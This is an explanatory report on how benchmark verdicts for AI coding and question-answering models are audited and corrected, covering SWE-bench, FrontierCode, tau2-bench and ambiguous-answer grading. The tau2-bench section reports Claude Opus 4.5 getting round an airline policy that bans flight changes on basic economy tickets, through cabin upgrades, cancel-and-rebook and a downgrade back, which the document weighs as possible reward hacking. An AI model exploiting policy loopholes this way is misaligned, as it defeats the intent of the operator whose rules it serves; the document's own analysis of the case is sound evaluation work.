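When a grader rejects answers that are equivalent to the reference answer, changing the grader is usually better than overriding its verdicts one at a time. Anthropic reports doing this in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 for BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark in which models search a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. It rewrote the LLM judge's instructions because the original ones caused the judge to reject correct answers. It then re-graded responses from OpenAI's GPT-5, whose score rose from 70.12% to 72.89%.

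The question doesn't produce a single verdict for an ambiguous item, which needs an accepted set.

### How OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench has had more public adjudication than almost any other benchmark, largely because its tests weren't written for it. Each problem starts with an issue, a user's report of a fault or missing feature in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A developer resolved the issue with a pull request, a set of proposed changes that included new tests. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. The developer wrote those tests to check one particular solution, sometimes after a discussion that the model can't read.

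OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function accepted a setting called `copy` but ignored it, and asked whether they had missed something. The project's developers decided to retire the setting, and their test requires a deprecation warning in the exact words they had agreed on. A patch that makes `copy` work therefore fails, and so does one that retires the setting with a differently worded warning. A reviewer who had seen only the issue could reasonably accept either patch.

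To remove such problems, OpenAI recruited 93 developers experienced in Python, who had to pass a test based on 50 problems its engineers had already labelled. Three developers separately reviewed each of 1,699 randomly chosen problems. They rated two faults from 0 to 3: an issue that left out too much, and tests that would reject valid solutions. One developer's rating of 2 or 3 on either fault, which counted as severe, was enough to remove the problem.

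The developers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague issue descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed the 68.3% that had these or other major faults, leaving about 540. It kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, including as many as possible that would take an engineer more than an hour. OpenAI accepted that this strict filter would discard some sound problems.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set and 16% on the original. An easier mix of problems could explain part of the increase, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the review had removed impossible problems at every difficulty level.

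### The 2026 audit

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. To find out whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

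Of these 82 problems, 49 (35.5% of all the problems reviewed) had tests that enforced details of one implementation and so rejected many working solutions. Another 26 (18.8%) had tests that checked for features the description didn't mention. OpenAI called the first kind of test "narrow" and the second "wide". The other seven problems (5.1%) had miscellaneous faults.

All 82 items had passed the 2024 review, in which a single objection was enough to remove an item. The flaws are easy to overlook, as the following case shows.

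**pylint-4551.** Pylint checks Python code and includes a tool, pyreverse, that draws class diagrams. A user pointed out that pyreverse ignored type hints, which state what type of value a variable holds. In the user's example, a class had a variable `a` with the hint `str` and the default value `None`. The user wanted the diagram to include "something like" `a : String`.

The official fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name, but the issue never mentions it. If a model's patch puts the same logic in a function with another name, Python raises an import error before any test checks a diagram.

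A reviewer who had read only the issue would run pyreverse on the user's example and check whether the type appeared. If it did, the response would deserve a pass. But the import error alone doesn't justify an override, because a working patch and a broken one could both produce it. The reviewer still has to run the patch, or adapt the tests to the patch's function names and run them.

**sympy-18199.** SymPy is a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers *x* that satisfy

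*x*ⁿ ≡ *a* (mod *p*)

which means that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user reported that the function missed the root *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should return 0, because 17 × 17 and 0⁵ both leave remainder 0 when divided by 17.

The pull request that fixed the missing zero also resolved two other issues and extended the function to composite moduli (values of *p* that are not prime), which is a much larger job. Modulo 15, for instance, *x*² ≡ 1 has four roots (1, 4, 11 and 14), and finding them all usually means solving the equation modulo 3 and modulo 5 separately, then combining the results. SWE-bench gave models only the report about the missing zero, but its tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often fixed the reported fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

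A competent person who had seen only that report would accept a patch that returns the missing zero. The benchmark's designers could repair the item by deleting the tests for the other two issues or adding the missing requirements to the description.

### What the 59.4% applies to

The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. Some press reports gave a much larger share. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, for example, applied the 59.4% to all 500, which would mean about 297 flawed problems. But the best model was passing about 405 problems, so it would have had to pass roughly 200 of those 297, even though OpenAI described the flawed problems as extremely difficult or impossible.

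The true share could still be above 16.4%, because the audit left out the other 362 problems. If o3 solved those problems consistently, their tests must accept at least one solution, but the tests could still reject other valid solutions or accept wrong ones. Choosing problems by how often a model fails them is a poor way to find tests that accept wrong solutions.

The flawed tests also favor models that have memorized the official fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from around Django version 4.1. An equally skilled model without that memory would probably fail. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers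 switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI.

### The SWE-Bench Pro audit

OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then covered the flagged tasks.

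In one review, AI agents examined each task several times. They could run the tests and search the project's code, which helped them tell a missing requirement from one that a careful programmer would infer. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each task. They formed their own opinions from the description, the tests and the official fix before looking at the automated analysis, and they escalated disagreements and uncertain cases.

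| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share with weak tests as the main fault | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in about 69 tasks, and the agents in about 30. The engineers also more often found several faults in the same task. The two groups' fault categories overlapped in 74% of cases.

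OpenAI concludes that the agents were conservative and missed some of the faults that people saw. The engineers may also have been too quick to find fault, since a filter had already flagged every task they reviewed. "Not broken" was not the most common label for any of the 286 tasks, so it is unclear why the engineers' total is 249. Including some unflagged tasks would have shown how often the engineers called a normal task broken.

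Reviewing those unflagged tasks would also have improved the overall estimate. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, but nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found faults in 3% of the items its own method had not flagged. The same rate here would add about 13 broken tasks, though one filter's miss rate is weak evidence of another's.

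A model can pass a broken task. A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587 tasks, and even by the agents' count only 531 are sound, so it must pass at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests probably explain some of these passes. A model may also guess a hidden requirement or remember it from training.

After the audit, OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. It argues that tests from pull requests make poor answer keys because developers write them to check a particular change. It hopes that experienced developers will build new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

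### Patches that pass but shouldn't

Most complaints about SWE-bench concern correct patches that fail its tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for the opposite error in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, whether they would accept patches that had passed. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects and reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, including 265 that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed.

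The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers without knowing which ones humans had written. The projects had already accepted all 47, but the maintainers accepted about 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests would not have been accepted. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers than under the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

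The adjustment rests on a small sample. With 32 acceptances out of 47, the 95% interval for the human rate runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's published error bars omit this uncertainty. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers are equally strict with good human patches and good AI patches.

Maintainers rejected about half of the SWE-bench passes they reviewed, but not every rejection means the pass was a false acceptance. They gave one of three main reasons for each rejection: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. A reviewer should override the pass for either of the first two reasons, but not for poor quality alone, because SWE-bench asks a model to resolve an issue and doesn't ask for code in the project's preferred style. A verbose patch that works has met the stated task, although a maintainer may be right to send it back.

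Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches that didn't fix the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would have failed the tests with an earlier model passed them and fell short only on quality. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on quality. A single "would not merge" rate doesn't show these differences, so a team that wants to correct SWE-bench scores also needs the reasons. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and current models may do better.

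Maintainers rated the 47 rejected human patches as 90% of the way to being acceptable on average, so many of the rejections were probably over minor unfinished details. A reviewer who wants to change a pass to a fail should therefore name a concrete defect, preferably an input that makes the code give a wrong result, rather than just say "I wouldn't merge this."

METR also had the maintainers review the 31 patches that had failed the tests, which covered 27 issues. They found a valid patch for only one issue. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that 59.4% of often-failed problems had serious flaws, because the two studies measured different things. A patch for a problem with an unfair test can still be wrong for other reasons, and the maintainers could reject a working patch for its quality. OpenAI also chose problems that a strong model kept failing, where flaws should be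 most common. One in 27 is a rough estimate, compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 18%.

### FrontierCode

A benchmark meant to measure whether maintainers would accept a patch can include their requirements in its grading from the start, as the AI company Cognition did with FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each one. The developers divided their criteria into "blockers", which would stop them accepting a patch, and less serious points of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero.

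Much of the adjudication happens before any model attempts a task. The developer who wrote the task plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a wrong solution past the grader, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. If the wrong solution passes or the valid one fails, the criteria need more work. For tasks with many possible solutions, an LLM can also adapt the tests to the names and error messages in a model's code, and the tests then run as usual. This would resolve a case like pylint-4551 without a human override.

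Some blockers are still open to dispute. In one task, the model must add a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning message in the codebase. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program behaves correctly, but the patch fails because of a blocker. Lu and colleagues argue that the code now depends on `LOG_WARNING()` always writing to the same place as the error output, which a later change could break.

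Competent reviewers could disagree about whether this patch should fail. The instructions cover every warning message, and the later lines of a warning are part of the message, so a strict reviewer could call the patch incomplete. Another might accept it and leave a comment. Failing the patch is defensible, but the task would be fairer if the instructions mentioned long messages.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) relies even more than the first version on what models can infer. It has 43% more blockers per task and puts more weight on "thoroughness", meaning requirements that a model should work out from the instructions and the code. In one example, the user reports a bug that also exists in a closely related part of the program, and a patch that fixes only the reported copy fails. The reviewer's question supports failing the patch as long as the second copy is easy to find and clearly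 the same fault, but it wouldn't support demanding a fix for every other weakness nearby.

This distinction is narrow. In sympy-18199, the other two issues concerned the function the model had to repair, so one could call the tests for them a check of thoroughness. But a request to return a missing zero gives no hint that the user also wants support for composite moduli, whereas repeating the same fix in a second place needs no new decision about what the program should do.

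Cognition also changed or replaced the developers' original fix in 80% of the new tasks, up from 60% in the first version. During review, it often found rare cases that the original fixes handled wrongly, and in one task an AI agent found a security hole in code that the project had already accepted. Some of the changes may not have been corrections, but the 80% figure is a reason to distrust any benchmark that uses accepted human code as its answer key without checking it.

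The stricter version separates models more. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on version 2.0, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The new criteria can't account for the whole drop, because the tasks are also larger and come from more projects. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the blockers are fair.

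### A solution nobody expected: the airline customer

The hardest overrides involve a response that obeys the rules in a way the rules' writer hadn't considered. Sierra's τ²-bench tests AI agents on simulated customer service. In its airline section, some customers ask to change a basic economy flight. The airline's policy forbids this, so the benchmark expects the agent to refuse.

The policy doesn't allow flight changes on basic economy tickets, but Claude Opus 4.5 often found a way to make them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reproduces its reasoning in one case. The policy lets every customer change cabin "without changing the flights", and it allows flight changes on all other tickets. The model therefore proposed to upgrade the customer to a higher cabin, at the customer's expense, and then move the flight by two days. In other conversations it cancelled the booking and made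 a new one, reasoning that this wasn't a modification. The benchmark scored these responses as failures.

There is a good case for overriding the fail, because each step is permitted on its own, the airline receives the higher fare, and a human agent who knew of the route might well offer it. But the policy is clearly meant to stop people from buying the cheapest ticket and then changing the flight, and one could read "without changing the flights" as a ban on combining the two steps. The case for an override is weakest when the agent then moves the customer back to basic economy, a variation Anthropic also describes, because the customer ends up with a changed basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids.

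Anthropic's accounts differ in emphasis. The announcement calls the solution legitimate and says it failed only because nobody had anticipated it. It adds that similar behaviour elsewhere could count as reward hacking, or gaming the rules. The system card describes the same behaviour as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. Anthropic also had an interest in the decision, since an override would raise its model's score.

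It didn't simply count the disputed responses as passes. It produced a corrected version of the airline section, sent the changes to the benchmark's developers, and published both sets of scores:

| Model | Original | Corrected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | +17.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% | +7.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% | +14.9 points |

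The corrected version also fixes other faults in the tasks and their grading. These fixes probably account for much of the change in scores, because Opus 4.1 gained almost as much as Opus 4.5, although Anthropic reports the loopholes only for Opus 4.5. The table therefore can't show how much the unexpected solutions lowered Opus 4.5's score.

Rewording the policy is a better remedy here than an override, because competent people can disagree about what the policy allows. When Anthropic told the model that the airline wanted to prevent every route to a changed flight, the behaviour stopped. An airline that doesn't mind the upgrade route could write that into the policy instead, and the answer key would then have to include that route as correct. Anthropic advises against using the original airline section to compare models.

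### The case against overriding

The main argument for leaving automated verdicts alone is that a program gives the same response the same verdict every time, whoever built the model. People are less consistent, as METR's maintainers showed when they rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted. If each team overrides verdicts as it sees fit, two teams could publish different scores for identical responses, and readers could not tell which was right.

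But a fixed rule can repeatedly make the same error. The tests for pylint-4551 reject every patch without a function called `get_annotation`, even if the patch works. A model can't predict this hidden requirement and can meet it only by luck or memory. Teams can also keep most of the benefit of fixed rules if, for each override, they change the answer key or tests and re-grade every model's stored responses. All models are then graded the same way, and anyone can inspect the change. Overriding a single verdict makes sense mainly when the fault affects only one response.

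A second objection is that a good argument can persuade reviewers to accept a bad response. Models write fluent explanations of their own work, and Opus 4.5's reasoning in the airline case includes a confident claim that its plan is within the policy. A reviewer who reads that claim first may adopt the model's interpretation without noticing the other one. Elaborate writing misled the LLM judge that Li and colleagues tested, and it may also mislead people. Developers who dispute a verdict on their own model can be persuasive too.

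The audits in this section suggest some defences. OpenAI's engineers had to judge each SWE-Bench Pro task before seeing the automated analysis, and it would also work to have reviewers judge an item before reading the model's explanation of its answer. METR hid the author of each patch. A team can also require evidence that someone else can check, such as a test run to change a fail to a pass, or a failing input to change a pass to a fail. If neither side has such evidence, the team should keep the automated verdict and flag the item. None of this helps if a team looks only for cases where its own model was unfairly failed, because even correct overrides then distort the comparison.

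Careful review also takes a lot of work. The 2024 review of SWE-bench took more than 5,000 individual assessments and still left at least 82 flawed problems in place. The 2026 audit needed at least 828 assessments for 138 problems. When reviewers can't check everything, it makes sense to start with faults in answer keys and tests, because correcting one can fix the verdicts for every model.

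## Grading items that have more than one valid answer

Correcting an answer key works only if the question has a single correct answer. The earlier question about the days between 3 March and 10 March has two, 6 and 7, so replacing one with the other in the key would only change which correct responses are marked wrong.

Items with more than one valid answer are common, though estimates depend on how thoroughly researchers look for other answers. *A²Search* (2025) estimates that between 7.0% and 19.7% of the questions in seven question-answering benchmarks have valid alternative answers. The figure for Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, is 12.7%, but the method counts only alternatives that five models happened to produce. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) paid people to search Wikipedia for every reasonable answer to questions from the same source, and found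 more than one answer for over half of the questions.

Designers have six main options for such an item:

| Option | Applied to the March question | Effect on difficulty | What the item then measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite it | Ask "How many days after 3 March is 10 March?" | Usually easier | Ability to answer one precise question |
| Widen the accepted set | Accept 6 or 7 | Easier, including for a guesser | Ability to answer under some reasonable reading |
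| Require a stated assumption | Accept "7, counting only one of the two dates", but not "7" alone | Harder | Also whether the model notices the ambiguity |
| Grade each reading separately | Ask for both answers, with the reading behind each | Harder | How many readings the model can find and answer |
| Score against human ratings | Give "7" a score of 0.8 if 80% of raters accept it | Depends on the raters | Agreement with a group of people |
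| Drop it | Remove the question | The remaining set is usually easier | Performance on clear questions only |

The best way to handle an item with more than one valid answer depends mostly on whether the ambiguity is accidental. If a question about dates doesn't say whether to count the first and last day, rewriting it loses nothing, because the question wasn't meant to test that. But if a benchmark tests whether models can recognise offensive remarks, disagreement about what is offensive is part of the subject.

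### Rewriting or dropping the item

*Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) measured how much rewriting questions can change scores. The title is an item from Natural Questions. The answer key lists Manchester City and GPT-4o answered Leicester City, but the question doesn't specify the championship, the year or what counts as richest. In samples from four benchmarks, a small language model flagged between 15.9% and 53.4% of the questions as underspecified.

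GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the flagged questions to fit the existing keys, and each model answered the other's rewrites. The score measures how many words a response shares with the key. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o's score rose from 37.0% to 57.3% and Gemini's from 38.8% to 50.0%. On TriviaQA, whose quiz questions already contain plenty of detail, Gemini's score fell slightly.

Huang and colleagues point out that these gains are an upper limit, because the models that rewrote the questions could see the answer key. The rewritten questions shared few words with the answers, but a question can hint at its answer without repeating its words. The model that flagged questions as unclear was right on only 71% to 77% of labelled examples, so some of the flagged questions were probably clear to begin with.

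Rewriting a question to fit its key can also preserve a wrong key. One flagged question asked for the code name of a landing barge that provided hot meals. Its key was "Operation Neptune", the naval part of the Normandy landings. A reviewer should therefore work out which answers are valid before deciding which reading to keep.

Dropping ambiguous items avoids this risk. OpenAI did so when it built SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). A second person answered each question, and OpenAI removed it if the two answers differed or the second person thought the answer was open to dispute. An estimated 3% of the remaining items had errors, and ambiguity was one of the most common causes. For example, one question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying distance.

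A stricter filter catches more of these items but also discards good ones. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), a study of whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers, used a filter that removed any question pair with a hint of ambiguity. In a test, about 2% of the pairs the filter kept were still ambiguous (95% interval 0.6% to 7.0%). Strict filtering made sense for that study because answers to ambiguous questions could have been mistaken for unfaithful reasoning, while losing clear questions only made the dataset smaller.

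Removing disputed items usually raises scores, so a higher score after such a change doesn't mean the model has improved. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports each step in cleaning SimpleQA. The step that dealt with questions whose sources conflicted cut the set from 1,218 items to 1,073 and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0% to 56.5%.

### Accepting any valid answer

Some benchmarks need their ambiguous items to measure what they were built to measure. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of asking whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may answer no, taking "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch reader may answer yes, knowing it as a slur from the Second World War. A safety benchmark without such items would leave out many of the judgements that content moderators have to make.

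Their framework gives each item a valid response set, which contains every answer that is correct under at least one reasonable reading. For the Cheesehead item, the set is {yes, no}. The framework then distinguishes two scores:

score against the key = P(response = key)

true performance = P(response is in the valid response set)

If the key is itself a valid answer, every response that matches it is correct, so the score against the key can never exceed true performance. In a simulation with randomly generated data, the gap between the two widened as the share of items with several valid answers grew. The simulation illustrates the argument but doesn't show how large the gap is on any real benchmark.

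The gap can also differ between models. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, 12 of them ambiguous, and two models perform as follows:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear items passed, out of 88 | 70 | 68 |
| Ambiguous items answered under the key's reading | 3 | 8 |
| Ambiguous items answered under another valid reading | 8 | 1 |
| Ambiguous items answered wrongly under every reading | 1 | 3 |
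| **Score under the key's reading only** | 73% | 76% |
| **Score under any valid reading** | 81% | 77% |
| **Score with the 12 items removed** | 79.5% | 77.3% |

Model B wins if only the key's reading counts, and Model A wins under the other two rules. Model A passed two more of the clear items, but Model B chose the key's reading on five more of the 12 ambiguous ones. Ambiguous items reverse the ranking when the model that trails on clear items gains a lead on the ambiguous ones that is larger than its deficit. If Model A had led by more than 12 clear items, no way of grading the ambiguous ones could have put Model B ahead.

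The winner can also depend on whether graders accept any valid reading or remove the ambiguous items. If Model A had answered 9 of the 12 ambiguous items validly and Model B all 12, Model B would lead by 80% to 79% with any valid reading accepted, but Model A would still lead with the items removed.

Listing the valid answers to every item can be expensive, so Guerdan and colleagues propose two ways to put bounds on true performance with less work. In simplified form, assuming that every key is a valid answer, they work like this:

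- The prevalence bound needs only the share of ambiguous items, which a team can estimate from a random sample. If the share is 12%, at most 12 of Model A's fails could be valid answers, so its true performance lies between 73% and 85%.
- The partition bound needs to know which items are ambiguous. Model A has already passed 3 of the 12, so only 9 verdicts could change, and the range narrows to between 73% and 82%. For Model B it is 76% to 80%.

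The two partition ranges overlap, so the team would have to examine the responses to the ambiguous items before it could say which model is better. The ranges also depend on correctly identifying the 12 ambiguous items. Guerdan and colleagues suggest treating items with low agreement between raters as ambiguous, but raters can disagree for other reasons, such as inattention.

An accepted set is also impractical for some clear questions. No list could contain every correct response to "Give an example of a sentence with a semicolon." *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) therefore excludes such open questions from its scoring of response quality. A judge can instead check each response against evidence. In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025), the judge compares a response with the reference answer alone if only one answer is possible, and with both the reference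 answer and a source text if more than one is possible.

### AmbigQA: finding every reading

Researchers in open-domain question answering, where a system answers factual questions without being given a source document, had to deal with ambiguity early on. Five people annotated each test question in the open version of Natural Questions, and their answers matched only 49.2% of the time. Min, Michael and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to ambiguous questions.

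AmbigQA provides annotations for 14,042 user questions. For the development and test sets, two people independently searched Wikipedia for all plausible answers to each question. If they found several, they also rewrote the question to fit each one. A third person checked and combined their work unless the answers already matched exactly. For example, one user had asked when the film *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* came out. It premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November, so the item has two answers, each with a question that mentions the relevant event.

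Many of these ambiguities aren't visible in the question. "How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career?" has two correct answers, 69.5 and 91.5, because two American football players share the name. A reviewer who only rereads the question will miss such cases, and even careful searchers miss some. The first two annotators' answers overlapped by only 60.8 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. After the third person checked the answers, their overlap with the researchers' own answers on 50 questions was 89.0.

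A system that takes the full AmbigQA test must produce all the answers and a rewritten question for each. This is much harder than giving one answer, and it measures research and explanation as well as factual knowledge. The test also requires a complete and accurate list of each question's readings. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) re-examined AmbigQA's annotations and found missing readings, factual errors, and supposedly ambiguous questions that had only one answer as originally worded. The paper repaired 96 questions by hand and added four new ones.

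Later benchmarks require different kinds of response. ASQA requires a long answer that summarises the different possibilities. Sun, Cohen and Salakutinov (2023) used it to test their system in *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions*. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) introduced a dataset of 5,653 ambiguous questions for systems that ask the user what they meant. Asking for clarification suits a conversation, but an ordinary benchmark has no user to reply.

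An alternative that takes less work is for the model to choose one reading, state it, and answer accordingly. The grader then checks that the reading is reasonable and that the answer follows from it. This discourages what Gur-Arieh and colleagues call "ambiguity collapse", in which a model settles on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones. But a grader shouldn't fail a model for not stating its reading unless the instructions required it.

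### EfficientQA: strict and lenient scores

The EfficientQA competition, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2020, tested systems on questions from Natural Questions. The automated grader accepted a response only if it exactly matched one of up to five reference answers, after minor clean-up. The organisers then sent the leading systems' answers to human raters (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*, 2021).

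Three raters judged each answer. They marked it "definitely correct" if it was right under a usual interpretation of the question, "possibly correct" if it could be right under some interpretation, or "definitely incorrect". The strict score counts answers that at least two raters marked definitely correct. The lenient score counts answers that at least two raters marked either definitely or possibly correct. The table gives the results for five of the eight systems. Its last column gives the strict score on only the 51.5% of questions that the organisers classed as unambiguous.

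| System | Automated score | Strict score | Lenient score | Strict score, unambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS UnitedQA | 54.00% | 65.80% | 78.12% | 78.24% |
| FB Hybrid | 53.89% | 67.38% | 79.88% | 82.65% |
| FB system | 53.33% | 65.18% | 76.09% | 79.12% |
| UCLNLP-FB system | 33.44% | 39.40% | 47.37% | 42.06% |
| NAVER RDR | 32.06% | 42.23% | 54.95% | 49.71% |

Human raters ranked FB Hybrid above MS UnitedQA and NAVER RDR above the UCLNLP-FB system, reversing the automated order in both cases. The main cause was differences in wording rather than ambiguity. The organisers examined 50 questions where the automated grader had rejected a definitely correct answer, and in 60% of them the answer meant the same as the reference, such as "about 930 BCE" for "around 930 BCE". All eight systems scored 8 to 13 points higher under lenient scoring than under strict scoring, and their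 order stayed the same.

The organisers also report that the rankings stayed the same on unambiguous questions, which is true within each track. Across tracks, the FB system overtook MS UnitedQA, but their scores were less than a point apart on both sets of questions, so neither order means much. For systems further apart, the results suggest that ambiguity changes scores far more than rankings. A reversal like the one in the example with Models A and B can happen, but only when two models have similar scores and tend to interpret questions differently.

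FB Hybrid scored 15 points higher on unambiguous questions, but this score is hard to compare with the others because the organisers also required at least three of the five original annotators to have found a short answer. This requirement probably left questions whose answers were easier to find as well as clearer.

Pairs of raters agreed on whether a question was ambiguous only 61.3% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.23), so the organisers treated a question as ambiguous if any one rater did. All three raters agreed that "who has the most superbowl rings" was ambiguous, but not on which readings were reasonable. Each rater gave a different label to "Pittsburgh Steelers", which is correct if the question is about teams. Two raters called "Tom Brady" definitely correct, although two coaches have more rings. Lenient grading therefore needs a written rule about which readings count, or scores will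 depend on the raters' guesses about what the user meant.

### Asking raters for every acceptable answer

An accepted set treats each answer as either valid or invalid. When people disagree about which answers are reasonable, a benchmark can instead score a response by the share of raters who accept it. That share depends on whether each rater picks one option (forced-choice rating) or marks every option they consider reasonable (response-set rating).

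Suppose 100 people judge whether two comments are toxic, and those who would accept either label choose "not toxic" when they can pick only one:

| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only "toxic" | 30 | 30 |
| Accept only "not toxic" | 70 | 20 |
| Accept either label | 0 | 50 |
| **Forced choice: pick "toxic"** | 30 | 30 |
| **Response set: accept "toxic"** | 30 | 80 |

The forced-choice results are identical, although most raters would accept "toxic" for the second comment and few would for the first. The lost information is clear from the arithmetic:

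share picking "toxic" = share accepting only "toxic" + *f* × share accepting either label

Here *f* is the chance that someone who accepts either label picks "toxic". A forced-choice survey measures only the left side of the equation, and many combinations of the three unknowns on the right give the same value.

This matters when a team uses human ratings to choose an LLM judge. One judge might accept either label for Comment 2, as half the raters would, but pick "toxic" when it can give only one. A forced-choice comparison would count this as disagreement with the majority. It would count a second judge that rejects "toxic" outright as agreeing, even though 80 of the 100 raters consider that label reasonable.

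Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied items with more than one valid answer in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models as judges. Judges chosen by standard forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describes language models judging whether summaries were fluent. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one forced-choice measure of agreement with people. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent, and choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead increased the error by 28 percentage points.

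An important limitation of the experiments is that the human ratings were all forced-choice, so nobody knows which other labels those raters would have accepted. The researchers tried a range of assumptions about how often a rater who picked the negative label would also accept the positive one, based on how the LLM judges behaved when asked for both forced-choice ratings and response sets. When they set this probability below about 0.2 to 0.3 for people, the best forced-choice measure did almost as well as response sets. The judges' own values for fluency ranged from 0.1 to 0.53, so the size of the problem for real raters remains uncertain.

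Guerdan and colleagues recommend avoiding a forced choice where possible, for instance by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both labels are reasonable. Otherwise, raters should mark every acceptable option. A team that already has forced-choice data can collect both forced-choice and mark-all-that-apply ratings for a small sample, then use them to estimate the rest. In the experiments, a sample of 100 worked almost as well as having mark-all-that-apply ratings for everything. These practices don't yet seem to be standard. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering*, a 2025 review, criticises the field's benchmarks for ignoring cases where several ratings are reasonable.

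A benchmark can also use response sets to grade models' answers. For Comment 2, a model that answered "toxic" would score 0.8 and one that answered "not toxic" would score 0.7, compared with 0.3 and 0.7 under forced choice. These scores measure agreement with a particular group of raters, so a different group could produce different scores. Each item also needs enough raters to give a stable average.

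### Hedging and listing every answer

A wide set of accepted answers can reward a model for listing several possibilities instead of choosing one. If a judge passes any response that contains an accepted answer, a model could list every date in November 2001 and pass the Harry Potter item. A wider set also helps a model that gives only one answer, because a random guess on a four-option multiple-choice item has a 25% chance of passing if one option counts as correct and 50% if two do.

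The usual remedy for hedging is to accept several answers but allow each response to give only one. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on the foundations of early literacy, does roughly this for its short-answer questions. The judge has a list of acceptable answers, and the model must answer in one to three words. Because "6 or 7" fits within that limit, the judge also needs an instruction to fail any response that offers alternatives.

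A benchmark that asks for several answers can penalise the wrong ones instead. AmbigQA does this with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

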